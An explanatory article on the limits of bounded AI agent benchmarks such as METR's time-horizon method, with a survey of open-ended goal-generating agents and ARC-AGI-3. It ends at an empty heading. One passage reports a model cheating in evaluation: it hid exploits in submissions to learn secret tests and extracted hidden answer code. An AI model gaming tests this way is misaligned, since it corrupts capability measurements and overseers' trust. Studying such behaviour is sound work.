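# Open-ended autonomy skills that bounded AI agent tests leave out

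## What bounded task suites test and why they are built that way

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that the work is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or text. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the tools, the instructions and any memory the agent has.

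Researchers mostly measure agents with bounded tasks, in which the test-maker fixes the goal, the resources and the end state in advance. For example, an agent might get a broken program and a computer to work on, and the task ends when the program passes specified checks. A task suite is a collection of such tasks, and an agent's score reflects how many it completes.

Autonomy in the everyday sense takes more than completing bounded tasks. Someone who opens a shop with no instruction beyond "make a profit" has to choose what to aim for, find money and people, keep going for months, deal with people who try to cheat them, and notice when a piece of work is finished or hopeless. The designers of a bounded task take care of most of this in advance. An agent's record on such tasks therefore leaves open how it would manage without that preparation, and judging how much it leaves open requires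 knowing how the tests work.

### How METR arrives at a time horizon

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the choice of length. Agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step, so a measure that grows with the number of steps should capture what limits them. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said that models can solve olympiad mathematics but still fail at slightly harder versions of booking a flight. He wanted a measure that factors out expertise and gets closer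 to "agency more broadly", though he said he did not want to over-claim.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a suite of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems of about eight hours each, and 66 were single-step questions that take a person seconds. In one of the shortest tasks, the agent picks which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, it writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the goal is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast by moving work onto a graphics processor, without losing any function.

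METR then pays professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. They have about five years' experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and can earn bonuses for success and speed. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the rating is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task is rated at two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). An ordinary average would be two hours and twenty minutes because it gives more weight to the slowest person. The seven RE-Bench tasks are each rated at eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the task. The researchers had no human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so they estimated them.

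Next, the agents attempt the same tasks. METR currently does six independent runs per task, each of which ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its allowance. A program inside the task environment scores the run, and a threshold determines whether that score counts as success or failure. Staff and automated checks then look for reward hacks, which are runs that earned their score by a trick without solving the task.

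The last step fits a curve. Kwa and colleagues model the chance that an agent succeeds at a task as

p(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the h and β that best match the agent's recorded successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is by construction the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

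For a hypothetical agent with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.86, a 24-minute task gives log 120 − log 24 = 1.61, using natural logarithms. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.38, and σ(1.38) is about 0.80, so the agent's 80% horizon is 24 minutes. The same calculation gives success rates of roughly 89% on a ten-minute task and 23% on an eight-hour task. The agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. This gap is typical; Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon is therefore still unreliable on one-hour tasks.

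METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in its list of common questions that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used for comparison are those of people new to the project. On a handful of problems from METR's own code, the maintainers worked 5 to 18 times faster than the outside contractors.

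### Where the numbers stand

Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025, with the horizon doubling roughly every seven months in between. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, reached four hours and 50 minutes. METR then moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, but kept the same method. On that suite, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, presumably because few of those tasks take people that long.

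By June, task length was no longer the only problem. METR (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had run in its standard harness. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

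METR has published new measurements since October 2026 and extended the tasks. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had tested the model on five long tasks, including a restricted version of a public competition in AI research engineering and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. The larger change came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on public models' ability to do AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a digest of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new version of the time-horizon plot includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. According to the same coverage, growth remains exponential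 for some capabilities, and the doubling time on the earlier plot was four months. The 16-hour reading for Claude Mythos Preview comes from the older suite, so it describes the frontier in spring, not in November.

A single model's time horizon deserves less trust than the overall trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but individual horizons varied much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and an error in human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous poster on the forum LessWrong, but the code is public and the direction of the result agrees with what Kwa and colleagues wrote about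 their own estimates.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. It finds that difficulty barely rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

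When Kwa and colleagues applied the same calculation to their human testers, they got a time horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid the testers for up to eight hours per task. They attribute much of this gap to the payment scheme, which rewarded people for guessing quickly or for giving up and moving on to a task that suited them better. Stopping early was a sensible decision under that scheme, but it was scored as a failure.

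### Why the tasks come closed

METR describes its tasks as "self-contained and well-specified, with clear success criteria". An HCAST task includes instructions, which run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and starter resources, which are typically code, data and documentation. It also includes a scoring function, a piece of code that returns a number between zero and one. Before using a task, METR checks that at least one person can complete it from the instructions given.

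The first reason METR gives for making tasks self-contained is fairness to both humans and models. Most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the project. A contractor without that background would take far longer than an employee, or fail, so the recorded time would reflect the missing background more than the task's difficulty. Including everything needed in the task package gives a person and a model the same starting information.

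The need for automatic grading narrows the tasks most. Rein told AXRP that models are much easier to test in fields where software can verify the output; nobody has a simple script that decides whether a short story is any good. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring constrains the form of the answer and tends to leave less room for open-endedness and value judgements. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selection effect applies to AI benchmarks generally, because mechanical marking favours clear-cut work over messy real jobs. METR's own researchers found lower success on messier tasks, so they and Naam largely agree on this point.

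Time and cost also affect how task suites are built. An evaluation takes about 1,000 agent runs. METR estimates that these should finish in a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and the manual review of suspicious runs stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. Paying people to attempt the tasks costs even more, which influences what the tasks contain. In very few of them does a single mistake have severe consequences, partly because people would fail such tasks more often and METR would have to pay for more attempts to get one successful completion time.

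Closed tasks are also easy to repeat. Their environments mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them, so each run starts from the same state, and a 2026 model can face the same problem as a 2024 model. A market with live competitors could change on its own. If an agent did better there in the second month than in the first, the agent might have improved, or a rival might have closed.

Rein told the AXRP podcast that METR had two reasons, besides ease of measurement, for staying with software, machine learning and security. METR worries most about risks that depend on skill in those fields, and AI developers concentrate their efforts there. He conceded that this focus overstates how good models are at everything else.

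### Five abilities that a closed task does not call for

The first open-ended ability is *subgoal formation*, which means turning a vague objective into concrete aims of one's own choosing. This involves more than planning the steps towards a stated target. An agent that must make a program 30 times faster has plenty to plan, but it never has to ask whether speed is what the owner needs. An open-ended goal, one with no fixed end state, requires the agent to work that out.

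*Resource acquisition* means obtaining money, computing power, accounts, customers or help that the agent did not have at the start. *Persistence across sessions* means continuing to pursue a goal after the working context has been cleared. A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so a longer project depends on notes or stored memory that the agent writes, finds again and relies on. A single long run does not show whether an agent can do this, because the agent may never have to resume work that is no longer in its context.

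*Coping with hostile parties* is the ability to pursue a goal while other people or programs try to deceive, exploit or outcompete the agent. It includes telling hostile parties from honest ones, since an agent that trusts nobody will make few sales. Finally, *completion judgement* is deciding correctly whether a task is finished, needs more work or should be dropped. An agent can fail at this by stopping too early or by polishing or persisting without end.

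The eight-hour trading task is useful to compare with an instruction to run a shop. That instruction is realistic, since an AI agent has run a real shop in San Francisco.

| Who supplies it? | "Make this trading program 30 times faster" | "Run this shop at a profit" |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The task-maker, with a target number | The owner names profit; the agent chooses what to sell, to whom and at what price |
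| Resources | The task-maker: code and a computer | The owner provides a start; the agent finds suppliers, customers and further money |
| Memory | The run itself; nothing carries over from other runs | The agent, through records that must outlast each session |
| Opponents | Nobody | The outside world: rivals, hagglers, fraudsters |
| End point | The task-maker: a submission or a time limit, then an automatic mark | Nobody; the agent judges when each job is done, and the shop has no final state |

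### Untested and absent

The claim that task suites do not test these abilities is easily confused with the claim that models lack them. The first claim is about test design, and anyone can mostly confirm it by reading how METR builds its suites. Kwa and colleagues state that none of the original tasks involves interacting with other autonomous agents, that few make a scarce resource matter, and that the task environment rarely changes on its own.

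Bounded suites do test some open-ended skills in a limited way. Five tasks in the original suite asked for code that would hold up against an adversary, although no adversary took part. Agents also have to decide when to submit, and HCAST tasks test a small part of that judgement by penalising only early submission. When Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs, they attributed 16 of the 32 by OpenAI's o1 to abandoning the task prematurely, against 8 of 31 by an older GPT-4. These counts provide some evidence about completion judgement, even from a closed test. They do not show that o1 was worse at judging when to stop, because it failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did.

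The second claim is about the models, and a suite can't support it without testing the ability in question. If no task requires an agent to raise money, the results don't show whether it could. The opposite inference fails for the same reason. A horizon of 16 hours does not establish that a model could run something without a brief for 16 hours, let alone a year. People make both mistakes, and which one seems to depend a good deal on what they already expected of AI.

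The cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol is an awkward case for a bounded suite. The agent found source code that nobody meant it to see, and METR has good reason to treat this as a breach of the rules, since a time horizon full of such runs would measure the wrong thing. But it is also a small case of an agent getting something that nobody had supplied. The suite treats such runs as contamination to be removed or re-scored, so the headline number leaves out whatever they might indicate about the model's wider abilities.

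Evidence that an agent lacks an ability has to come from settings where it had the chance to use that ability and did badly. Even then, the cause may be the harness rather than the model. For example, an agent may forget its purpose overnight because its model is weak or because its harness gave it nowhere to write things down.

METR's November update partly provides such settings for judgement, but not for the other abilities. In one exercise, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers marked by hand. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful, though METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, where models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. The measured shortfall therefore seems to be shrinking. The work was still commissioned, however, since METR decided that the models should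 make an evaluation, supplied the means, and judged when the result was good enough.

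## Research on agents that invent their own goals

Research on open-endedness leaves more up to the system than METR's evaluation-design exercise did. It studies programs that keep inventing new problems for themselves and developing the skills to solve them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the subject began in artificial life, which tries to use software to reproduce the endless novelty of biological evolution. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) presented it to a wider public in *Open-endedness* as "the last grand challenge you've never heard of".

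Most systems in this field are methods for training an agent and are not deployed to do a job. They generate goals because practising suitable goals in a suitable order makes a learner more capable. The work is still directly relevant to subgoal formation, because researchers vary how an agent chooses its goals and measure the effect.

### What counts as open-ended

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that a system is open-ended for an observer if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to that observer. These things can be anything that comes in a sequence, such as aircraft designs, game strategies or obstacle courses.

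Suppose the observer has seen everything up to time t and tries to predict what the system will produce at a later time T. Write L(t, T) for the expected error of that prediction. The two conditions are:

- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnable: for every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

Novelty means that whenever an observer stops watching, there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict. Learnability means that watching for longer helps the observer predict any given future item better.

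A television that shows only random noise is learnable, because the observer gets better at predicting it by learning how often each shade appears. But it fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned this, next year's picture is exactly as hard to predict as tomorrow's. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels, each switch is surprising, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails. The Go program AlphaGo meets both conditions for human observers. During training it kept finding moves that professionals thought unlikely, and people who studied its play won more often against it, yet later versions could still beat them.

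Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited period. Their example is AdA, an agent that practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. The novelty of its abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so they count it as open-ended for that period. In practice, every claim of open-endedness has to be limited to a period, because no finite experiment can show that novelty will never run out.

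By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended. As with the noisy television, an observer who had modelled the training data would eventually find nothing new in its output. Hughes and colleagues concede that retraining on new data and the model's ability to recombine ideas from its context both weaken this argument. They propose joining language models to algorithms that search for novelty. Later work has kept the definition. For example, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an open-ended system as one that continuously generates novel and learnable challenges.

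### Choosing goals by learning progress

The definition describes a system from the outside, but an agent that picks its own goals needs a signal that it can compute for itself while it learns. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the reward normally comes with the task. *Intrinsic motivation* means rewards that the agent generates internally. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) traces curiosity methods that use such rewards back to 1991. Some of them reward the agent for meeting things it failed to predict, but such an agent could sit in front of the noisy television forever.

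An *autotelic agent* generates, selects and practises its own goals. The term combines the Greek words for "self" and "goal", and *HERAKLES* (2025) uses it for agents that aim at continuous self-improvement. To choose among goals, many of these agents use *learning progress*, the rate at which the agent is getting better at a goal. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it as

LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) − P_t(g)

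where P_t(g) is the agent's chance of achieving goal g after t training episodes, and k is the number of further episodes it spends on g. The agent can't observe its future success rate, so it uses recent change as a stand-in:

ALP(g) = | P_t(g) − P_{t−N}(g) |

The "A" stands for absolute. Taking the absolute value means the agent also practices skills whose success rate is falling, so it returns to those it is forgetting.

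A hypothetical robot with three possible goals makes 80% of its choices in proportion to absolute learning progress (ALP), which is how fast its success rate on each goal is changing, and the other 20% at random. MAGELLAN uses the same mix late in training.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | ALP | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup (mastered) | 95% | 95% | 0 | 7% |
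| Stack two cups (learnable) | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 87% |
| Lift the house (impossible) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 7% |

A robot that sought success would keep picking up the cup, and one that sought difficulty would keep trying to move the house. A robot that followed learning progress would mostly practise stacking, without anyone labelling the goals. If its success at picking up the cup later fell to 85%, the absolute learning progress (ALP) for that goal would rise to 0.10, and the robot would spend about 39% of its practice on the cup and 55% on stacking.

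Repeating this choice throughout training produces an *automatic curriculum*, a sequence of tasks that follows the learner's ability without a teacher writing it. However, a goal that is too hard only for now shows zero progress, just like an impossible one, which is a reason to keep choosing some goals at random. Progress measurements are also noisy. If the true success rate is 30% and the robot measures it from 20 attempts, luck will typically shift the result by about ten percentage points, so chance can easily look like progress. With thousands of goals, measuring more carefully would take up most of the agent's time.

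### POET: obstacle courses that grow harder with the walkers

Learning progress selects from goals that already exist. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system at Uber AI Labs that also makes new ones. In it, simulated two-legged robots try to cross obstacle courses in two dimensions. A small neural network controls each robot, and a short list of numbers describes each course, such as how high the stumps are and how wide the gaps. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained network, then repeats three steps:

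1. It creates new courses by randomly changing the numbers of existing ones, using only parent courses on which the paired robot already scores at least 200 points. It drops candidates on which the robot scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and gives priority to the courses that differ most from earlier ones.
2. It improves each robot on its own course by trying many slightly altered copies of the network and shifting towards those that score well.
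3. It tries robots on each other's courses and replaces a course's robot whenever a visitor does better.

A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the far end with at least 230 points. To test whether POET's indirect route mattered, the researchers used the same optimisation method to train new networks directly on courses that POET had invented and solved. The best scores from five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The robots learned to stop at the first serious obstacle, because falling lost them 100 points.

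The researchers next gave the direct method a gradual curriculum from flat ground towards the target course, with the same computing budget as POET. It could often handle the easiest of three difficulty levels but fell short on the two harder ones. In each run, POET made roughly 19,000 attempts to replace one course's robot with a robot from another course, and about half succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched off this exchange, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

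Moving robots between courses can help them learn to walk better. In one case, a robot on flat ground had learned to move forward without fully standing up, which was good enough there. Its descendant on a course with small stumps kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand and jump. When POET moved this descendant back to the flat course, it reached a score of 349. The crouching robot, which had the same amount of training but only on flat ground, scored 309 and never learned the better walk.

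The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the test courses were ones POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to reach a target chosen in advance. Their result shows that a system that makes its own problems can learn skills that direct training misses, but it doesn't show that such a system is better at a given task.

POET keeps generating new courses, but the five kinds of obstacle, their maximum sizes, the robot's body and the scoring formula stay fixed. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to plateau once its robots can cross every terrain the encoding allows. Its successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original demonstration still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

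### Voyager: a language model proposes the next task

Randomly changing a list of numbers can produce new obstacle courses, but most worlds have no such list. Large language models can instead propose goals in ordinary words. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 this way in Minecraft, a video game with no set end in which players gather materials, make tools and build.

At each step, Voyager gives GPT-4 a description of the player's surroundings and possessions, a list of completed and failed tasks, and the overall goal of "discovering as many diverse things as possible". GPT-4 proposes a task that should be within reach, such as making a stone shovel. It then writes a program to carry out the task and revises it using the results and error messages the game returns. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager stores the program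 in a skill library, where later programs can build on it. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager asks GPT-4 for a different task.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. On average, it made wooden tools after six rounds and iron tools after 21. AutoGPT, a popular program that has a language model break a large goal into subgoals, took 92 and 135. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of its three runs. The other agents were developed for text-based tasks and had to be adapted to Minecraft, so these comparisons probably overstate Voyager's advantage.

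The most relevant result for subgoal formation comes from tests that changed one component of the system at a time. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one, the agent found 93% fewer items. A task order designed by people also did worse than GPT-4's, perhaps because it ignored the player's current situation. The rest of the system stayed the same in these tests, so the difference comes from how the agent chose what to do next.

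Random choice is a weak baseline in Minecraft, however, since many tasks are impossible until the player has the right tools. GPT-4 had also learned from a large part of the internet, presumably including plenty of advice on the game, so Voyager may have been recalling a sensible order of tasks more than working one out. It still sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game.

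Wang and colleagues supplied the overall goal, the game and the set of basic commands, and none of these changed during a run. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up that adds images, notes that the prompt for choosing tasks focuses on collecting resources "from wooden to diamond", so the steady progress from wooden to diamond tools looks less like Voyager's own idea. But GPT-4 did choose the specific tasks along the way, and nobody approved them one by one.

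### OMNI: filtering out tasks that are learnable but dull

Learning progress can also reward an agent for learning things that don't matter. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that could go on forever learning to arrange knives and forks in slightly new patterns. Each pattern is learnable, so each generates learning progress, but the agent learns little of value. Formulas for novelty tend to fail here too, since an agent can satisfy them with trivial variations.

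OMNI uses a language model to identify tasks people would find interesting. The model receives a description of the environment and a list of what the agent can already do, then sorts the remaining tasks into interesting and boring. OMNI samples tasks at random, weighting each by the agent's learning progress on it and multiplying the weight of boring tasks by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They kept 15 tasks from the game as the interesting ones and added 90 boring variants, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They also used 1,364 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". They counted a task as learned when the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives the median of ten runs.

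| How the agent got its next task | Crafter: tasks learned (of 105 possible) | Crafter: interesting tasks learned (of 15) | BabyAI: tasks learned (of 1,364) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 |

OMNI learned more tasks overall, including more boring ones, even though it spent less time on them. It doubled performance in BabyAI, but the average success rate there stayed below 1% for every method. Replacing the language model with a perfect judge of which tasks were interesting hardly changed the results.

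That perfect judge used the researchers' own labels, which limits what the experiment can show. The researchers made the boring tasks by nearly copying the interesting ones and, in further tests, by combining or rewording them. The language model could recognise all these boring tasks, but spotting a repeat is easier than predicting which unfamiliar task will be useful.

A further experiment, in a simulated kitchen, removed the fixed list. GPT-4 invented tasks as training went on and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed each one. When the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up the apple, GPT-4 proposed picking up the knife, slicing the potato with it, and finding the coffee machine. OMNI learned more tasks than both comparison methods, but those methods had to practise randomly assembled tasks, most of which were too difficult. In *OMNI-EPIC*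 (2024), language models write the code for the environment as well as the task. The system then compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive and asks a model whether it is interestingly different.

### MAGELLAN: predicting progress on goals not yet tried

Language models can propose far more goals than an agent can test, so the agent cannot measure its learning progress by trying each one. MAGELLAN instead uses the agent's own language model to predict the agent's chance of success on a goal, and training adjusts that prediction to match recent outcomes. Since the model represents similar goals in similar ways, practice on one goal also updates the predictions for goals like it. The system keeps earlier versions of the predictor and calculates absolute learning progress (ALP) as the absolute difference between the old and current predictions.

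Gaven and colleagues tried this in Little-Zoo, a text world in which an agent picks up objects and combines them to grow plants and animals. A goal consists of an instruction and a set of objects. For example, "Grow lion" is impossible without water, because the plants that start the food chain need it. Of the 25,000 goals the researchers sampled, 80% were impossible, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters.

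After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN had reached at least 90% success in every category of goal. No other method did so unless people had first sorted the goals into groups. On goals outside the training set, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, on a scale from zero to one. A method that tracked each goal separately was off by 0.53, and one using the expert groups by 0.09. The method with expert groups also learned faster, partly because it could set aside all the impossible goals at once, but MAGELLAN came close to its performance without needing experts to sort the goals.

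MAGELLAN's agent is autotelic in a narrower sense than the term suggests, because it chooses what to practise, and in what order, from goals that the researchers supplied. The researchers could replace the goals during training, and the agent adapted when its experience carried over to the new ones. They advise against generalising their findings to real-world settings because they used a small model and a controlled environment. HERAKLES trains a high-level and a low-level controller together to deal with a related difficulty, that goals become more complex as an agent learns.

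### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Much of the later work applies open-ended search to an agent's own program. The best-known example is the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025. Zhang and Clune had both worked on OMNI, and Clune had also worked on POET. The machine's name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would increase its expected utility. Such proofs are out of reach in practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark results instead, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026).

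The system starts with a coding agent that edits its own harness code to produce a new agent, and coding tests measure how well the new agent works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an archive of these agents that grows into a branching tree, so the search can follow many paths at once. Like POET's collection of courses, the archive lets the system return to a variant that didn't look best when it appeared.

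The open-ended part of the Darwin Gödel Machine is the agent's code, including its tools and working methods. The underlying language models stay frozen, and the benchmark score remains the objective, as *Recursivism* (2026), a paper on art theory, points out. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that the procedure for generating self-improvement instructions is also fixed, and that people wrote it specifically for coding tests. Because every agent in the tree is trying to do better at the same kind of test, the system is better evidence that an agent can find new methods than that it can find new goals.

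Its successors change different parts of this arrangement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop further using a measure of whole lineages, according to the same survey. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience during self-improvement. *Hyperagents* lets the agent edit the improvement procedure itself, and compares this with versions that have a fixed procedure or no archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits *Hyperagents* with gains across several domains and calls the result "fully open-ended". Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, that label would require evidence that the agents keep surprising an observer, which a higher benchmark score doesn't provide.

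### Do these systems only choose inside a space that people drew?

A common objection to this research is that designers do the creative part when they set the boundaries of the space their systems search, so the systems don't invent goals. POET, for example, could never have generated a swimming task for its robots. Hughes and colleagues accept much of this objection, since they attribute the limits of POET and AdA largely to the range of tasks those systems could generate.

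Supporters of the research reply that every agent has such limits. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, argue that "there is no absolute open-endedness", because every system's architecture, objectives and environment constrain it. They want agents whose behaviour appears unbounded even though their implementation is bounded. Designers can also widen the limits considerably. POET built its courses from five kinds of obstacle, while a system like OMNI-EPIC can in principle create any environment that someone could program. Zhang and colleagues present their kitchen as a step towards a generator that could create any possible learning environment.

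An agent doesn't need unlimited freedom to invent its own goals, since people form their own goals within limits too. A narrower objection is harder to answer. It concerns how a system decides that a goal was worth pursuing, a standard that researchers still set. POET awards points for walking, and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark. Even when OMNI's language model invents a task and the check for it, the instruction to look for interestingly different skills comes from the researchers.

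How much a fixed standard of success matters depends on the ability. An owner who tells an agent to run a shop at a profit also sets the standard, so a system with a fixed standard can still show that it forms subgoals. Voyager comes closest to the shop example, since it received one vague objective and chose its own concrete aims. Most of the designs above also add a component that prompts for goals or selects them. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) explored the separate question of whether ready-made language-model agents take up projects when nothing in the set-up asks them to.

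The larger difference between Voyager and the shop is probably how quickly feedback arrives. In Minecraft, a badly chosen task wasted only a few rounds of prompting, and Voyager could see right away what had gone wrong. A shopkeeper who orders the wrong stock may not find out for weeks, after the money is spent. Voyager chose well partly because it could recover easily from mistakes. A fairer test of the same ability would make the agent deal with the consequences of its choices for longer.

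## Experiments that withhold the goal or leave it vague

Most general-purpose models run without a component that proposes the next task, as Voyager's does, and in many real jobs nobody states the objective clearly. Several experiments recreate these conditions.

An objective can be missing in different ways. A *hidden goal* has a right answer that the agent must discover, such as the aim of a board game whose rulebook is lost. A *vague goal*, such as "make a profit", gives a direction but leaves the details open, so many plans would satisfy it and many would not. With a *free choice*, the agent may pursue anything, so no answer is wrong, though some are more worthwhile than others. A model could do well at one of these and badly at the others. The best evidence is on hidden goals, probably because they are the easiest to score.

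### ARC-AGI-3: games without a rulebook

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games made by the foundation's own studio. The paper that introduces it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists goal-setting as one of four abilities the games test, alongside exploration, modelling and planning.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The model's prompt reads "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and gives no hint of what winning involves. When the player meets the hidden condition, a harder level begins.

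*Schema* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, describes one level in which the player must rotate a carried symbol and bring it to a goal, refuelling on the way at stations that work only once. A newcomer has to discover that the symbol matters, that its orientation matters and that fuel runs out, and then use these facts to plan the steps. Apart from the deliberately easy first levels, the foundation accepted only levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts.

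ARC-AGI-3 tests an agent on games whose goals are hidden. The agent forms its own subgoals, but the designers chose the final goal, and the game confirms each success.

### How the scores relate to people

The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 recruited 486 members of the public and gave them no instructions for the games. Ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The often-repeated statement that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means only that some people could solve each game, and a typical person may not solve them all.

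The score measures how many actions a player needs, including those spent on working out the rules. For level l, let h be the human baseline, which is the action count of a middling performer among the people who completed the level, and let a be the agent's count. The level score is

S_l = ( min(1.15, h / a) )²

A level the agent doesn't finish scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A further cap stops very fast play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones.

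An agent that clears the first three levels of a five-level game with twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25% on each. This is the square of the ratio of baseline actions to its own. Its game score is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 10%, compared with 40% at the human pace. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that squaring the ratio heavily penalizes unguided exploration and rewards working things out before acting. An agent can therefore score low because it found the goal slowly.

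People who got stuck on a level don't count towards its baseline, so the average person scores well below 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. OpenAI has an interest in this comparison, but an average below 100% is unsurprising. The private games, which the foundation uses to score models, are harder for people too.

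### What models got wrong in the spring

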